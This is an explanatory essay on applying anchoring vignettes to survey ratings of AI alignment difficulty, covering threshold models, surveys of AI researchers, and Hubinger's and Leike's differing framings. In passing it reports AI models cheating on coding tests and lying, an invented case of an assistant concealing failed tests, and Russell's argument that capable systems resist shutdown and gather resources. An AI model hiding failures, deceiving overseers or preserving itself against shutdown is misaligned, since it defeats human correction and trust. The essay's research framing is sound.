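# Anchoring vignettes for comparing ratings of AI alignment difficulty

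## What does a rating of alignment difficulty record?

An anchoring vignette is a short hypothetical case that every survey respondent rates on the same scale as the main question. Researchers use vignettes because people use answer categories differently. For example, two people with equally bad knees may call their pain "moderate" and "severe". Since everyone rates the same case, differences in their ratings show how they use the scale, and researchers can then remove those differences from the answers to the main question. The method dates from the early 2000s, when political scientists and health researchers wanted to compare answers across countries. AI researchers who rate the difficulty of alignment choose among equally vague categories, so the method could in principle help there too.

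Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Small failures are easy to produce. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, then moved the coin; the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. How hard it will be to prevent such failures in far more capable systems is a matter of judgement, because those systems do not exist yet, and judgements differ widely. On the related question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something about as final), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given a probability of 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the probability is effectively zero. Funders, governments and AI companies have to decide how much effort alignment deserves before the evidence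 is available, so they have good reason to ask researchers what they think.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that gave AI researchers a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives you exactly what you ask for, which may differ from what you want. The survey then asked: "How hard do you think this problem is, compared to other problems in AI?" More than half picked "harder" or "much harder". *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers a narrower group, about 125 people who work on alignment itself. Readers of such surveys want to compare optimists, who believe the difficulty is low, with pessimists, who believe it is high, but the comparison works only if "harder" means roughly the same amount of difficulty to every respondent.

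### From a belief to a ticked box

A rating of "harder" depends on two judgments by the respondent. The first is how hard they think alignment is. This is their believed difficulty, which can be pictured as a point on a continuous line from easy to hard. The second is which box that point falls in. The boundaries between the boxes are called thresholds, and no questionnaire defines them exactly.

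The line is a simplification, but people in the field use something similar. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* borrows a graph by the AI researcher Chris Olah that shows different levels of alignment difficulty. Its author thinks current language models are mostly well aligned but is very worried about future ones, and so would presumably mark different points on the line for each. A question that asks for a rating on the line therefore needs to specify which systems it covers.

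King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, the founding paper on anchoring vignettes, took the standard statistical model for answers in ordered categories and let the thresholds differ from person to person. With believed difficulty as the thing to measure, their rule becomes:

yᵢ = k  if  τᵢ(k−1) < dᵢ ≤ τᵢ(k)

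Here yᵢ is the category that respondent i ticks, dᵢ is the difficulty that respondent believes alignment has, and τᵢ(k) is the respondent's threshold between categories k and k+1. A scale with five categories has four thresholds, because the bottom category has no lower limit and the top category has no upper limit. King and colleagues also add random error to what the respondent perceives, so someone close to a threshold might tick the category below it one day and the category above it the next.

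An example with invented numbers shows the trouble. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

| Respondent | Believed difficulty | "Harder" starts at | "Much harder" starts at | Box ticked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 8 | Harder |
| B | 8.5 | 7 | 9 | Harder |
| C | 6 | 3 | 5.5 | Much harder |

B thinks alignment is much harder than A does, but both tick the same box. C ticks a different box from A despite holding the same belief. A reader who sees only the last column will mistake C, rather than B, for the most pessimistic of the group.

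The reader cannot work out the other columns from the last one. Adding 2 to a respondent's believed difficulty and to each of their thresholds leaves the answer unchanged. A larger sample does not help, because every new respondent adds a new set of thresholds. Most analysts assume, usually without saying so, that everyone shares one set. Anyone who reads a table of percentages by category as a table of beliefs makes that assumption. Background questions help little, because a factor such as working at a safety organisation might change both what people believe and where they put their thresholds. King and colleagues point out that without vignettes a model can separate two such effects only through the mathematical form that the analyst chose for the thresholds, which they consider a dubious basis.

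Differential scale use means that respondents' thresholds differ systematically. Its technical name is differential item functioning (DIF), a term from educational testing, where a question has DIF if equally able pupils have unequal chances of getting it right. In surveys, DIF can be a shift, where a respondent rates everything higher or lower than others do, or a stretch, where a respondent spreads cases further apart or closer together.

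King and colleagues illustrate thresholds with a survey question about age that has four possible answers: elderly, middle-aged, young adult and child. People in a country with low life expectancy might call anyone over 40 elderly, while Americans might use the word only from about 65. A 45-year-old in the first country would then answer "elderly" and a 60-year-old American would answer "middle-aged". An analyst who saw only these answers would wrongly conclude that the American was younger, and could make the same mistake about the two countries' average ages.

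Researchers can easily avoid this problem with age by asking for the date of birth. Many other subjects have no such simple check, so a large error can go unnoticed. King and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen on India, where Kerala has the longest life expectancy and also, by a wide margin, the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, with short lives and poor medical facilities, has among the lowest. The United States reports more illness than Kerala does. Taken at face value, the answers would make Bihar the healthiest of the three. Thresholds may not be the whole explanation, since people with better access to doctors also learn of more of their illnesses, but the case shows how much self-reports can differ from what they are supposed to measure. For alignment difficulty, researchers have no independent measure like life expectancy to check the ratings against.

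Clearer labels help, but King and colleagues note that after half a century of work on more concrete and standardised questions, many important surveys still fell short of full comparability. In another old method, the self-anchoring scale, respondents name the most extreme examples they can think of and place themselves between those examples. This fails when people know different extremes. A researcher who has spent years on an unsolved problem in mathematics will have a different "hardest problem imaginable" in mind from one who has spent years shipping products.

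### Vignettes and the two assumptions behind them

King and colleagues proposed measuring the thresholds rather than trying to write questions that make them equal. One of their surveys asked people how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "No say at all" to "Unlimited say". Respondents then used the same scale to rate several invented characters who all lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks set to win. Moses cannot vote, thinks no one in government cares, and suffers in silence. Moses has the same amount of say no matter who reads about him, so if one respondent gives him "Little say" and another "No say at all", they are using the categories differently.

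Here is an invented example of a vignette for alignment: *A company finds that its coding assistant sometimes conceals failed tests from users. After two rounds of retraining, the behaviour no longer appears in any check the company runs.* Respondents would rate how hard the alignment problem was in this case, using the same categories as for alignment in general.

*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide on Gary King's website, describes the method as a subtraction. An answer about oneself reflects both the actual level and how the respondent uses the scale, while an answer about a vignette reflects only scale use, so subtracting the second from the first leaves the actual level. The real procedure has to be more careful because categories are not numbers, but the subtraction shows what must be true for any version to work.

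The method assumes response consistency, which means that each respondent uses the same thresholds for the vignettes as for the main question. King and colleagues give the example of a violation in which people feel inferior to the characters and so demand more of themselves before claiming "a lot of say". An AI researcher would violate the assumption by choosing "much harder" readily for the real problem, because policymakers may read the results, but reserving it for nearly impossible problems when rating a company in a vignette.

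The method also assumes vignette equivalence, which means that all respondents perceive the same level in a vignette, apart from random error. In the drinking-water cases, this assumption would fail if some respondents thought a story was about influence through elections, as its writers intended, and others thought it was about personal connections. With the coding assistant, it would fail if optimists took the clean checks as a sign that the repair had worked and pessimists took them as a sign that the assistant had become better at concealment.

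The correction can be worth making even if response consistency does not hold perfectly. *Anchoring Vignettes* explains that if respondents use the scale differently for the main question and the vignettes, the subtraction leaves that difference in the result, which is still better than the raw answer as long as the difference is smaller than the original distortion. The guide says this should normally be the case, because the same person with the same habits gives both answers. That is a reasonable expectation for mobility or eyesight, but it is less safe for a question on which respondents have taken public positions, since they may have a motive to distort their main answer and none to distort their vignette ratings.

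The correction removes only differences in how people use the answer categories, but a respondent can also misread the question. King and colleagues state that their method assumes people understand the question in the same way. For alignment this is doubtful. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find that the word covers three different goals: systems that reliably do the task they are given, systems that do not worsen harmful trends in society, and advanced systems that do not pursue aims of their own against human interests. Someone thinking of the first goal and someone thinking of the third are rating different problems, and no adjustment of thresholds will make their answers comparable. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, the organisers describe the same difficulty with other concepts and warn that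 such failures can be "silent", because the people who add up the answers may never learn that respondents had different questions in mind.

### Everyone rates the same thing

In a health survey, respondents each rate their own eyesight, so their ratings may differ because their eyesight does. In an alignment survey, respondents all rate the same thing, the difficulty of alignment. Once they agree on what "alignment" means, the differences between their ratings come from what they believe about its difficulty, how they use the scale, and chance.

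Expert surveys of countries look like the closer precedent. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, has about five experts rate each country on matters such as freedom from political killings. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe the threshold problem in almost the same terms as King and colleagues: Mary's "somewhat" may be Bob's "mostly". Their model starts from the equation

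perception = true value + error

and its purpose is to recover the true value. An expert who sees less freedom in a country than actually exists there is, for this purpose, mistaken, and the model gives less weight to experts whose ratings follow the estimated true values loosely. That makes sense for V-Dem, whose users want to know about the country and have little interest in Mary or Bob. Applied unchanged to ratings of alignment, the model would produce one estimate of how hard alignment is and count optimism and pessimism as error. Anyone who wanted to compare optimists with pessimists would have thrown away the very thing they meant to study.

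The correction should remove differences in how respondents use the scale and keep differences in what they believe. The model for self-ratings suits that aim better, even though nobody is rating their own health, because it gives each respondent a separate level, and that level can be a belief. King and colleagues assume that people perceive their own actual level correctly on average. In the adapted model, this means only that respondents know their own beliefs. It does not require AI researchers to perceive the true difficulty of alignment correctly on average, which would be a rash assumption. Corrected ratings could therefore show what each respondent believes, but not whose beliefs are correct.

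The change also makes vignette equivalence harder to satisfy. A respondent's own eyesight has little effect on how she reads a story about someone else's. But her belief about alignment is partly a belief about how AI systems behave in general, and she is likely to draw on it whenever she reads a story about an AI system. The belief that the survey is meant to measure can therefore affect the vignette ratings used to correct her answer.

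### No published application so far

No published survey of alignment difficulty appears to have used anchoring vignettes. Web and preprint searches in early December 2026 found none, though they could have missed a small or unpublished study. Any case for using them must therefore rest on the method's theory and its record in other fields.

The closest work on the forums where people discuss alignment surveys is about happiness. *Can we trust wellbeing surveys*, a pilot study on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers using vignettes to compare people's ratings of their own lives. According to the discussion there, respondents' scales must overlap, a requirement that would also apply to alignment. If one person's top category began below the point where another's bottom category ended, the first could rate a level of difficulty "much harder" and the second could rate the same level "much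 easier". A single middling vignette can partly test for overlap. If both assumptions hold and no respondent puts that vignette in the top or bottom category, all the scales overlap at least at that vignette's level.

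## Do people who say alignment is hard mean the same thing?

The main source of direct ratings of alignment difficulty is a survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For the 2023 wave, they wrote to people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied, 15% of those they reached. To keep the survey short, they gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, so 1,274 people rated the difficulty of alignment.

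AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording. Respondents first read a passage in which Stuart Russell describes two difficulties: an advanced system's objective may not match human values, and any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it finish its task. Russell adds that a system often sets variables that its objective leaves out to extreme values, and compares the result with the story of King Midas. Respondents then said whether this was an important problem, how valuable it was to work on it "today, compared to other problems in AI", and how hard it was, again compared to other problems in AI.

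| Compared with other problems in AI | Difficulty | Value of working on it today |
|---|---|---|
| Much easier / much less valuable | 3% | 8% |
| Easier / less valuable | 10% | 22% |
| As hard / as valuable | 30% | 39% |
| Harder / more valuable | 36% | 22% |
| Much harder / much more valuable | 21% | 9% |

The last column helps check the one before it, because almost the same people answered both questions on similar scales. Their answers about value were balanced, with 31% above the middle and 30% below, while their answers about difficulty split 57% to 13%. A general habit of picking high categories would have skewed both columns, so it cannot explain the whole result. Many respondents may still call a problem "harder" on slight grounds, since a person's threshold for "harder" may differ from their threshold for "more valuable".

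These ratings date from October 2023. Grace ran another wave in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists its results as "coming soon". In a 30 July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's (2025) forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, she also said they should be out soon. Searches in early December 2026 found no published results.

### Surveys that ask something close to difficulty

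Other researchers have surveyed the field without asking for a difficulty rating. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software, and one that saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. A third of the experts had never heard of "the AI alignment problem" or knew only the name.

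Field's results offer another check on how people use the scale, because agreement shows concern about AI risk on some statements and doubt about it on others. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", while academics averaged 3.27. On the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 4.71 and academics 3.95. Someone who agrees readily with everything would score high on both statements, so the gap must come from something else, either a real difference in belief or a different picture of the AI systems in question. The comparison is rough because only about ten safety researchers took part.

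Alignment researchers can appear pessimistic or hopeful depending on whether a survey asks about solving alignment or about making progress on it. Berg and colleagues at the company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, who generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. But the respondents were more hopeful than they expected their colleagues to be about making significant progress on alignment by then.

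In summer 2026 the research group CaML ran two rounds of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, explained that people they talked to had very different impressions of where the alignment community stood. One of the statements in *Community polls on alignment controversies*, a copy on another forum, is "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. People who agree with this statement could still disagree about whether such an intervention would be easy or nearly hopeless.

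Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) first put the second round's statements to a panel of 14 alignment researchers, in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. According to the follow-up report, *What is the alignment community thinking*, the panel answered privately on an 11-point scale from disagree to agree, and CaML meant the exercise as an initial probe to start discussion. To make the questions more precise, the organisers asked people to think about roughly the next two years unless a statement gave another timeframe, and added notes on words such as "useless" and "actionable".

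One reader still found the statements impossible to answer. He asked, for example, whether "Benchmarks will become useless" meant 90% or 99.9% of benchmarks, today's benchmarks or future ones, and how useless they had to become. He wrote that his answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions. He wanted questions precise enough for a forecasting site, and one of the organisers replied that greater precision might make the polls less accessible. Another respondent reported changing an answer "quite a lot" after a comment from the organisers showed that they had meant something else. Presumably that person now understood the statement differently, but had the same view of the subject and the same idea of what "agree" means.

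### Three reasons for different answers

Two researchers may rate the difficulty of alignment differently because they hold different beliefs about it, use different thresholds for each rating, or interpret the question differently. Vignettes correct only for the thresholds, so an analyst can easily mistake a difference in interpretation for a difference in belief.

"How hard is alignment?" leaves a respondent with several gaps to fill:

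- **Which systems?** A respondent may think of the assistants people use now or of systems far more capable than any person.
- **What counts as success?** It could be a model that passes its tests, or justified confidence that an advanced system will never try to seize power.
- **By when, and with how much effort?** Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who considers the risk "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. One respondent might rate the effort that alignment requires, and another the chance that people will fail to make it.
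- **Compared with what?** The 2023 survey specified "other problems in AI", but respondents work on different problems. Those problems can also start to look easier. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the date by which respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. A researcher who shared that change of view could have moved from "as hard" to "harder" without thinking any differently about alignment.

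The effect on a comparison can be written down. Let A(p) be how hard respondent A believes alignment is under version p of the question, and let B(q) be how hard respondent B believes it is under version q. If A heard p and B heard q, the difference between them is:

A(p) − B(q) = [A(q) − B(q)] + [A(p) − A(q)]

The first bracket is a disagreement, because it compares two people's beliefs about the same version. The second compares A's beliefs about two different versions, so it involves no disagreement at all. Here is an example with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 10:

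| Respondent | Present-day assistants | Systems more capable than people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 8 |

B thinks alignment is harder than A does in both cases. But if A answers about the more capable systems and B answers about present-day assistants, A's rating is 7 and B's is 3, so A looks more pessimistic by 4 points. That difference is the sum of −1 from their disagreement and +5 from answering about different systems. Even a perfect correction for thresholds would leave the ratings at 7 and 3.

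Differences this large do occur. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, some respondents, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated when every *occupation* would be fully automatable. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116. Because the groups were random, they should have had similar beliefs about AI and similar habits when estimating dates, so the 69-year gap must come from how the questions were asked. The paper lists some possible causes. Respondents may have taken the occupations question to be about whether employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to ignore this. They had also just considered several specific jobs, which may have affected their answers.

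Answers can also depend on whether a question is open-ended. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers said in their own words what worried them. Only about 3% raised existential risk. When Grace and her colleagues asked for probabilities, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some of the contrast may reflect differences between the two samples, but a researcher can also think an outcome 10% likely without mentioning it when asked about worries in general.

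AI Impacts looks for misunderstandings by having test respondents think aloud as they answer, and it asks about several topics in more than one way. It reports only one wording of the difficulty question, so nobody can measure how much that wording affects the answers.

### What the word "alignment" covers

The three meanings of "AI alignment" described earlier come from Jha and colleagues, who trace the confusion to two choices people make when they use the term: what to align and what to align it with. People may want to align a system's measurable behaviour, AI in use together with the people and institutions around it, or the target a highly advanced system is really optimising for.

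Two researchers could agree on every fact in a paper, yet one might lower their rating of alignment's difficulty while the other raises theirs, because they have different concerns. Suppose developers find a way to make language models state fewer falsehoods. Someone who mainly wants reliable performance would consider the models better aligned, and someone concerned about misinformation would probably be pleased too. Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover may object, because a more competent system might also be better at deceiving the people who oversee it.

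Jha and colleagues base their case on how researchers use the term "alignment" in published work. That evidence shows that survey respondents could easily have different things in mind, but not how many do. The 2023 survey reduced this ambiguity by showing respondents Russell's passage and asking about "this problem" instead of "alignment". But Russell describes two difficulties, so one respondent could have rated how hard it is to specify human values, and another how hard it is to stop a capable system from acquiring resources.

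### Hubinger and Leike

Two public statements show how this works outside surveys. On 27 November 2025 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* and thanked Jan Leike, who also works on alignment there, for comments. In early 2026 Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", and wrote that he had never been more optimistic about alignment. Most readers would call Hubinger the pessimist and Leike the optimist.

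They largely agree about present-day models. Hubinger considers most current models well aligned. Leike reports that Anthropic's models improved markedly over six months of 2025 in tests where one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. He had been nervous earlier that year, when several companies' models cheated on coding tests or lied, but he found that fairly simple changes to training could greatly reduce such behaviour.

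They also agree that the hardest part lies ahead. Hubinger argues that developers can still correct today's models because people can read what the models do and spot the problems. He argues that this will stop working once systems do things too complex for people to understand. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" for the same reason. He says that aligning systems people can no longer check is an unsolved problem, and thinks that aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, might be "extremely difficult".

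One post sounds gloomy and the other hopeful mostly because Hubinger and Leike are judging different tasks. Hubinger asks whether developers can align systems that are smarter than they are. He thinks this could well be about as hard as the Apollo programme. If developers only had to train away misbehaviour they could easily detect, he would compare it to building a steam engine. Leike is optimistic about a much easier task. He says explicitly that developers don't have to align superintelligence directly. In his view, they need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and this model can then work on the harder problem.

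Their titles do not contradict each other either. The Apollo programme was hard and it succeeded, so someone who thought alignment was about as hard as Apollo could endorse both titles and Leike's subtitle.

Once Hubinger and Leike are talking about the same task, a smaller disagreement remains, which is a difference in belief about how safe it is to hand research over to AI as an intermediate step. Hubinger calls this "a very good plan", but he warns that aligning the automated researcher might itself require solving some of the hard problems, and that time may run out if people leave too much for the end. Leike expects people to be able to check the work of a researcher at about their own level, since alignment research is their own field, and expects progress towards such a system to come in small steps. He also worries that AI research could speed up and leave little time.

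In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery of users. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This supports Leike's view that AI can take over much of the work when success is measurable. But Chen and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which is the kind that worries Hubinger, so he could reasonably cite the experiment too.

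Differences in thresholds may play some part here, but we can't tell from the posts because neither author chose from a set of categories or rated a case that the other had also rated. Hubinger gives some probabilities, but Leike's post has no comparable figures. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe at 20–25% for the route that still concerns him most, in which developers train AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, and so reward it for gathering resources and power. He has lowered his estimate from 5–10% to 1–5% for another route, in which a model becomes misaligned merely from learning to predict text.

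Other commentators are also hard to sort into optimists and pessimists. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly to match the rising stakes. Whether that is encouraging depends on whether one is rating the trend or whether alignment is good enough.

### What the existing data can separate

The three explanations cannot be separated for the 2023 difficulty ratings. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, but each respondent rated only one problem, once, under one wording. The answers about value rule out a general preference for high categories, but the data don't show where each person draws the line between "harder" and "much harder". Many of the 21% who chose "much harder" are probably more pessimistic than the 36% who chose "harder", but it would be a mistake to say that all of them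 are, because the only evidence for any two respondents is the labels they chose.

The top category also covers very different views. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell himself was saying by autumn 2026 that alignment might be impossible. On the survey's scale he would have had to choose "much harder", as would anyone who thinks alignment will only take twice as long as other problems in AI.

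Hubinger, who calls alignment "hard," and Leike, who calls it "solvable," also differ only in wording. In the AE Studio survey, the alignment researchers who doubted that the field was on track to solve the problem were largely the same people who were hopeful about progress, so that contrast is verbal too. The disagreement over whether automated researchers can be trusted in time is real, because it remains when both sides consider the same step. It is less clear whether the disagreement in Field's results is real. The differences between safety researchers and academics are too large and consistent to be explained by a general readiness to agree, but Field did not ask them which AI systems they were picturing.

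## How far can scale use distort the gap between optimists and pessimists?

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two respondents, A and B, understand the question about alignment in the same way, so only their beliefs and thresholds can differ. Believed difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and the categories run from 1 ("much easier") to 5 ("much harder"). A's thresholds are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and B's are 1, 2.5, 4 and 5.5. A therefore ticks "harder" if believed difficulty is above 6 and up to 8, and B does so if it is above 4 and up to 5.5.

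| A believes | B believes | A ticks | B ticks | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | A real gap of 2 points vanishes |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4 | The order reverses |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3 | 5 | A gap of 0.6 points looks like two categories |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | A gap appears from nothing |

Even a reader who knew both sets of thresholds could not always work out the gap from the ratings. If both respondents tick 4, A is more pessimistic by somewhere between 0.5 and 4 points. B can also tick two categories higher than A while being less pessimistic, since A ticks 3 at a believed difficulty of 6 and B ticks 5 at 5.6. If they shared one set of thresholds, whoever ticked the higher category would always be more pessimistic, apart from random error.

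### Shift and stretch

B both shifts and stretches the scale relative to A. B's thresholds centre on 3.25 and A's on 5, so B tends to rate the same difficulty higher. B's are also closer together, at 1.5 points apart instead of 2, so B spreads the same cases over more categories. Together, the two differences give

B's threshold = 0.75 × A's threshold − 0.5

Applying the shift and the stretch to B's thresholds one at a time separates their effects. With the shift alone, B's thresholds would be 0.25, 2.25, 4.25 and 6.25, and B would tick 4 in every row of the table. The real gap would still vanish, the order would still reverse, and a gap would still appear where A and B hold the same belief, but the difference of 0.6 would look like one category instead of two. With the stretch alone, B's thresholds would be 2.75, 4.25, 5.75 and 7.25, and B would tick 3 in every row, just as A would with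 B's beliefs. The two-category gap therefore appears only when the shift and the stretch are combined.

A stretch changes ratings more the further they are from the middle of the scale. Suppose B's scale use differs from A's only by a stretch. If both believe the difficulty is 7.5, A ticks 4 and B ticks 5. If both believe it is 2.5, A ticks 2 and B ticks 1. B would look like a pessimist about hard problems and an optimist about easy ones. Most respondents in the 2023 survey rated alignment above the middle category, where a stretch is easy to mistake for pessimism.

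### From two people to two groups

Survey readers usually care more about groups than about individuals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every pessimist believes the difficulty is 7 and every optimist believes it is 5. Each group's average rating then depends on which thresholds its members use.

| Who uses which thresholds | Pessimists' average | Optimists' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
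| Half of each group uses A's, half uses B's | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Pessimists use A's, optimists use B's | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Pessimists use B's, optimists use A's | 5 | 3 | 2 |

When scale use is unrelated to belief, the group averages stay in the right order, and the gap is the same as if everyone had used A's thresholds. But half of the pessimists and half of the optimists tick 4, so you can't tell from a 4 which group a person belongs to. Chance can also distort the averages in small groups. In a group of ten pessimists, there is about a 5% chance that eight or more use B's thresholds, which would raise their average to at least 4.8. A larger sample reduces that error, but it doesn't help in the other two rows, where scale use is related to belief and the same gap in belief disappears or doubles.

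This protection holds only if the analyst groups people by something other than their rating, such as where they work. Suppose the analyst instead calls everyone who ticks 5 a pessimist and everyone who ticks 3 an optimist. In the table's half-and-half case, everyone who ticks 5 uses B's thresholds and everyone who ticks 3 uses A's. Sorting people by their answers therefore makes scale use differ between the groups, even though scale use is unrelated to belief.

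As with individual answers, an analyst cannot tell from the ratings alone which row applies, and asking more questions is not enough on its own. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of statistical methods, gives a five-question example in which raising one group's average level by 0.8 units and changing its thresholds to match leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The analyst would need to know that at least one question worked the same way in both groups. Vignettes are meant to provide such questions, and the next section uses them to correct A's and B's ratings.

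Random assignment deals with part of the problem without vignettes. Goff (2022), in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, compares two ways of studying money and happiness. If richer people more often say that they are satisfied with life, they may be happier, or they may just need less happiness before they say yes. A study of lottery players avoids this ambiguity because chance decides who wins, so winners and losers should have the same mix of thresholds for saying yes.

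Goff proves that the difference in average ratings then has the same sign as the effect, under three main conditions:

- The effect goes in the same direction for everyone.
- Nobody ticks a lower category because their level has risen.
- Winning does not itself change people's thresholds.

Thresholds can otherwise differ in any way, and can even be systematically lower for happier people, as long as they are unrelated to who wins.

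The organisers of a survey of AI researchers could use this result by showing a random half of respondents an argument for pessimism and comparing the two halves' ratings. But the argument might change what people mean by "much harder" as well as what they believe. Comparing existing optimists with pessimists is different from this experiment and more like comparing rich people with poor people, because nobody randomly assigns people to those groups. Goff also cautions that the result does not let researchers rank groups by their average level.

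### Do pessimists use the words differently?

Nobody has measured whether alignment pessimists and optimists place their thresholds differently, and a difference could distort the gap in either direction. Pessimists may reserve "much harder" for problems that are close to impossible, because they spend their time thinking about such problems or do not want to sound alarmist. The ratings would then understate the gap. Pessimists may instead use strong words more freely, because their colleagues do or because they want readers to act, in which case the ratings would exaggerate the gap.

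American politics provides a measured case of the gap being understated. Hare, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens’ Ideological Preferences and Perceptions*, used surveys in which voters placed both themselves and well-known politicians and parties on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Their model treats each placement of a politician as

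placement = shift + stretch × true position + error

Since the politicians' true positions are the same for everyone, the model can estimate each voter's shift and stretch from how they place the politicians, and remove both from the voter's self-placement.

Liberals tended to place everyone too far to the right and conservatives too far to the left, so both groups looked more moderate than they were. In 2012, 60% of Mitt Romney's voters placed Barack Obama at the most liberal position on the scale, while 31% of Obama's voters described both him and themselves as moderate or slightly liberal. Correcting for scale use reduced the measured overlap between the two parties' supporters by at least about 18% in each of the three elections studied.

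The correction assumes that voters disagree about labels and not about where Obama stands, which is debatable. But Hare and colleagues also had a check that does not depend on views of Obama. In a 2010 survey, people said whether they supported or opposed eight policies, so differences in how they use a seven-point scale could not affect their answers. Of those who called themselves moderates, 34% were in either the most liberal or the most conservative quarter of respondents on the policies.

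One suggested cause of the pull towards the middle is that "moderate" flatters people by implying they are reasonable. "As hard as other problems in AI" doesn't have that connotation, so the pull may be weaker in an alignment survey. A pessimist who wants to seem reasonable could still choose "harder" over "much harder".

Thresholds can also create or widen a gap between groups. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) examines child-rearing questions used to measure authoritarianism. In most of the data sets, Black respondents chose a given category at a lower level of authoritarianism than White respondents did, so two equally authoritarian people could give different answers, like A and B when both believe 5. An item about being well-behaved showed the opposite pattern. Even if researchers learned how pessimists use one question's categories, they could not safely assume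 that pessimists use another question's categories the same way.

### How large the differences are

The best general estimates come from research on wellbeing. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked 3,358 online workers in the United States to use a scale from 0 to 100 to rate 18 things that were meant to be the same for everyone. Half were pictures, such as a circle to be rated for how dark it was, and half were vignettes.

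A person one standard deviation above the average in shift gave ratings about 8 points higher than the average person did. With the average stretch set to 1, 95% of people had a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6, so a person at the top of that range would spread the same cases four times as far apart as a person at the bottom.

B rates a difficulty of 5 the way A would rate 7.3, a difference equivalent to 23 points on a 100-point scale. If shift and stretch are normally distributed, as Benjamin and colleagues assume, roughly one in twenty random pairs of their respondents would differ that much near the middle of the scale. This estimate includes only habits that people carry from one subject to another, which account for about three fifths of the differences in scale use. Habits specific to one subject would make such pairs more common.

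Differences between groups were much smaller than differences between individuals. Demographic characteristics such as age, income and education together explained only 7% of the variation in shift and 14% of the variation in stretch. If splitting alignment researchers into two equal groups also explained 7% of the variation in shift, the groups' average shifts would differ by roughly 4 points out of 100. On the 0–10 scale that is 0.4, or a fifth of the gap of 2 between the invented optimists and pessimists.

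Scale use could be more closely tied to beliefs than to demographics. Hare and colleagues found a correlation of −0.38 between ideology and shift, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation. With that figure, the distortion would be about 0.6, which would not erase a gap of 2 but could hide or reverse a small one.

These figures might not hold for AI researchers, who may share professional habits that online workers lack. *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"* (Kaiser, 2025) describes the method as a major innovation but calls for more diverse and reliable samples. Expert panels, discussed later, are a closer comparison.

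The size of the distortion also depends on the question. When Benjamin and colleagues corrected for scale use, the links between demographics and life satisfaction hardly changed, but several of the links between demographics and anxiety changed more. Groups used the scale more similarly around 70, the average rating for life satisfaction, than around 55, the average for being free of anxiety.

### Averaging the category numbers

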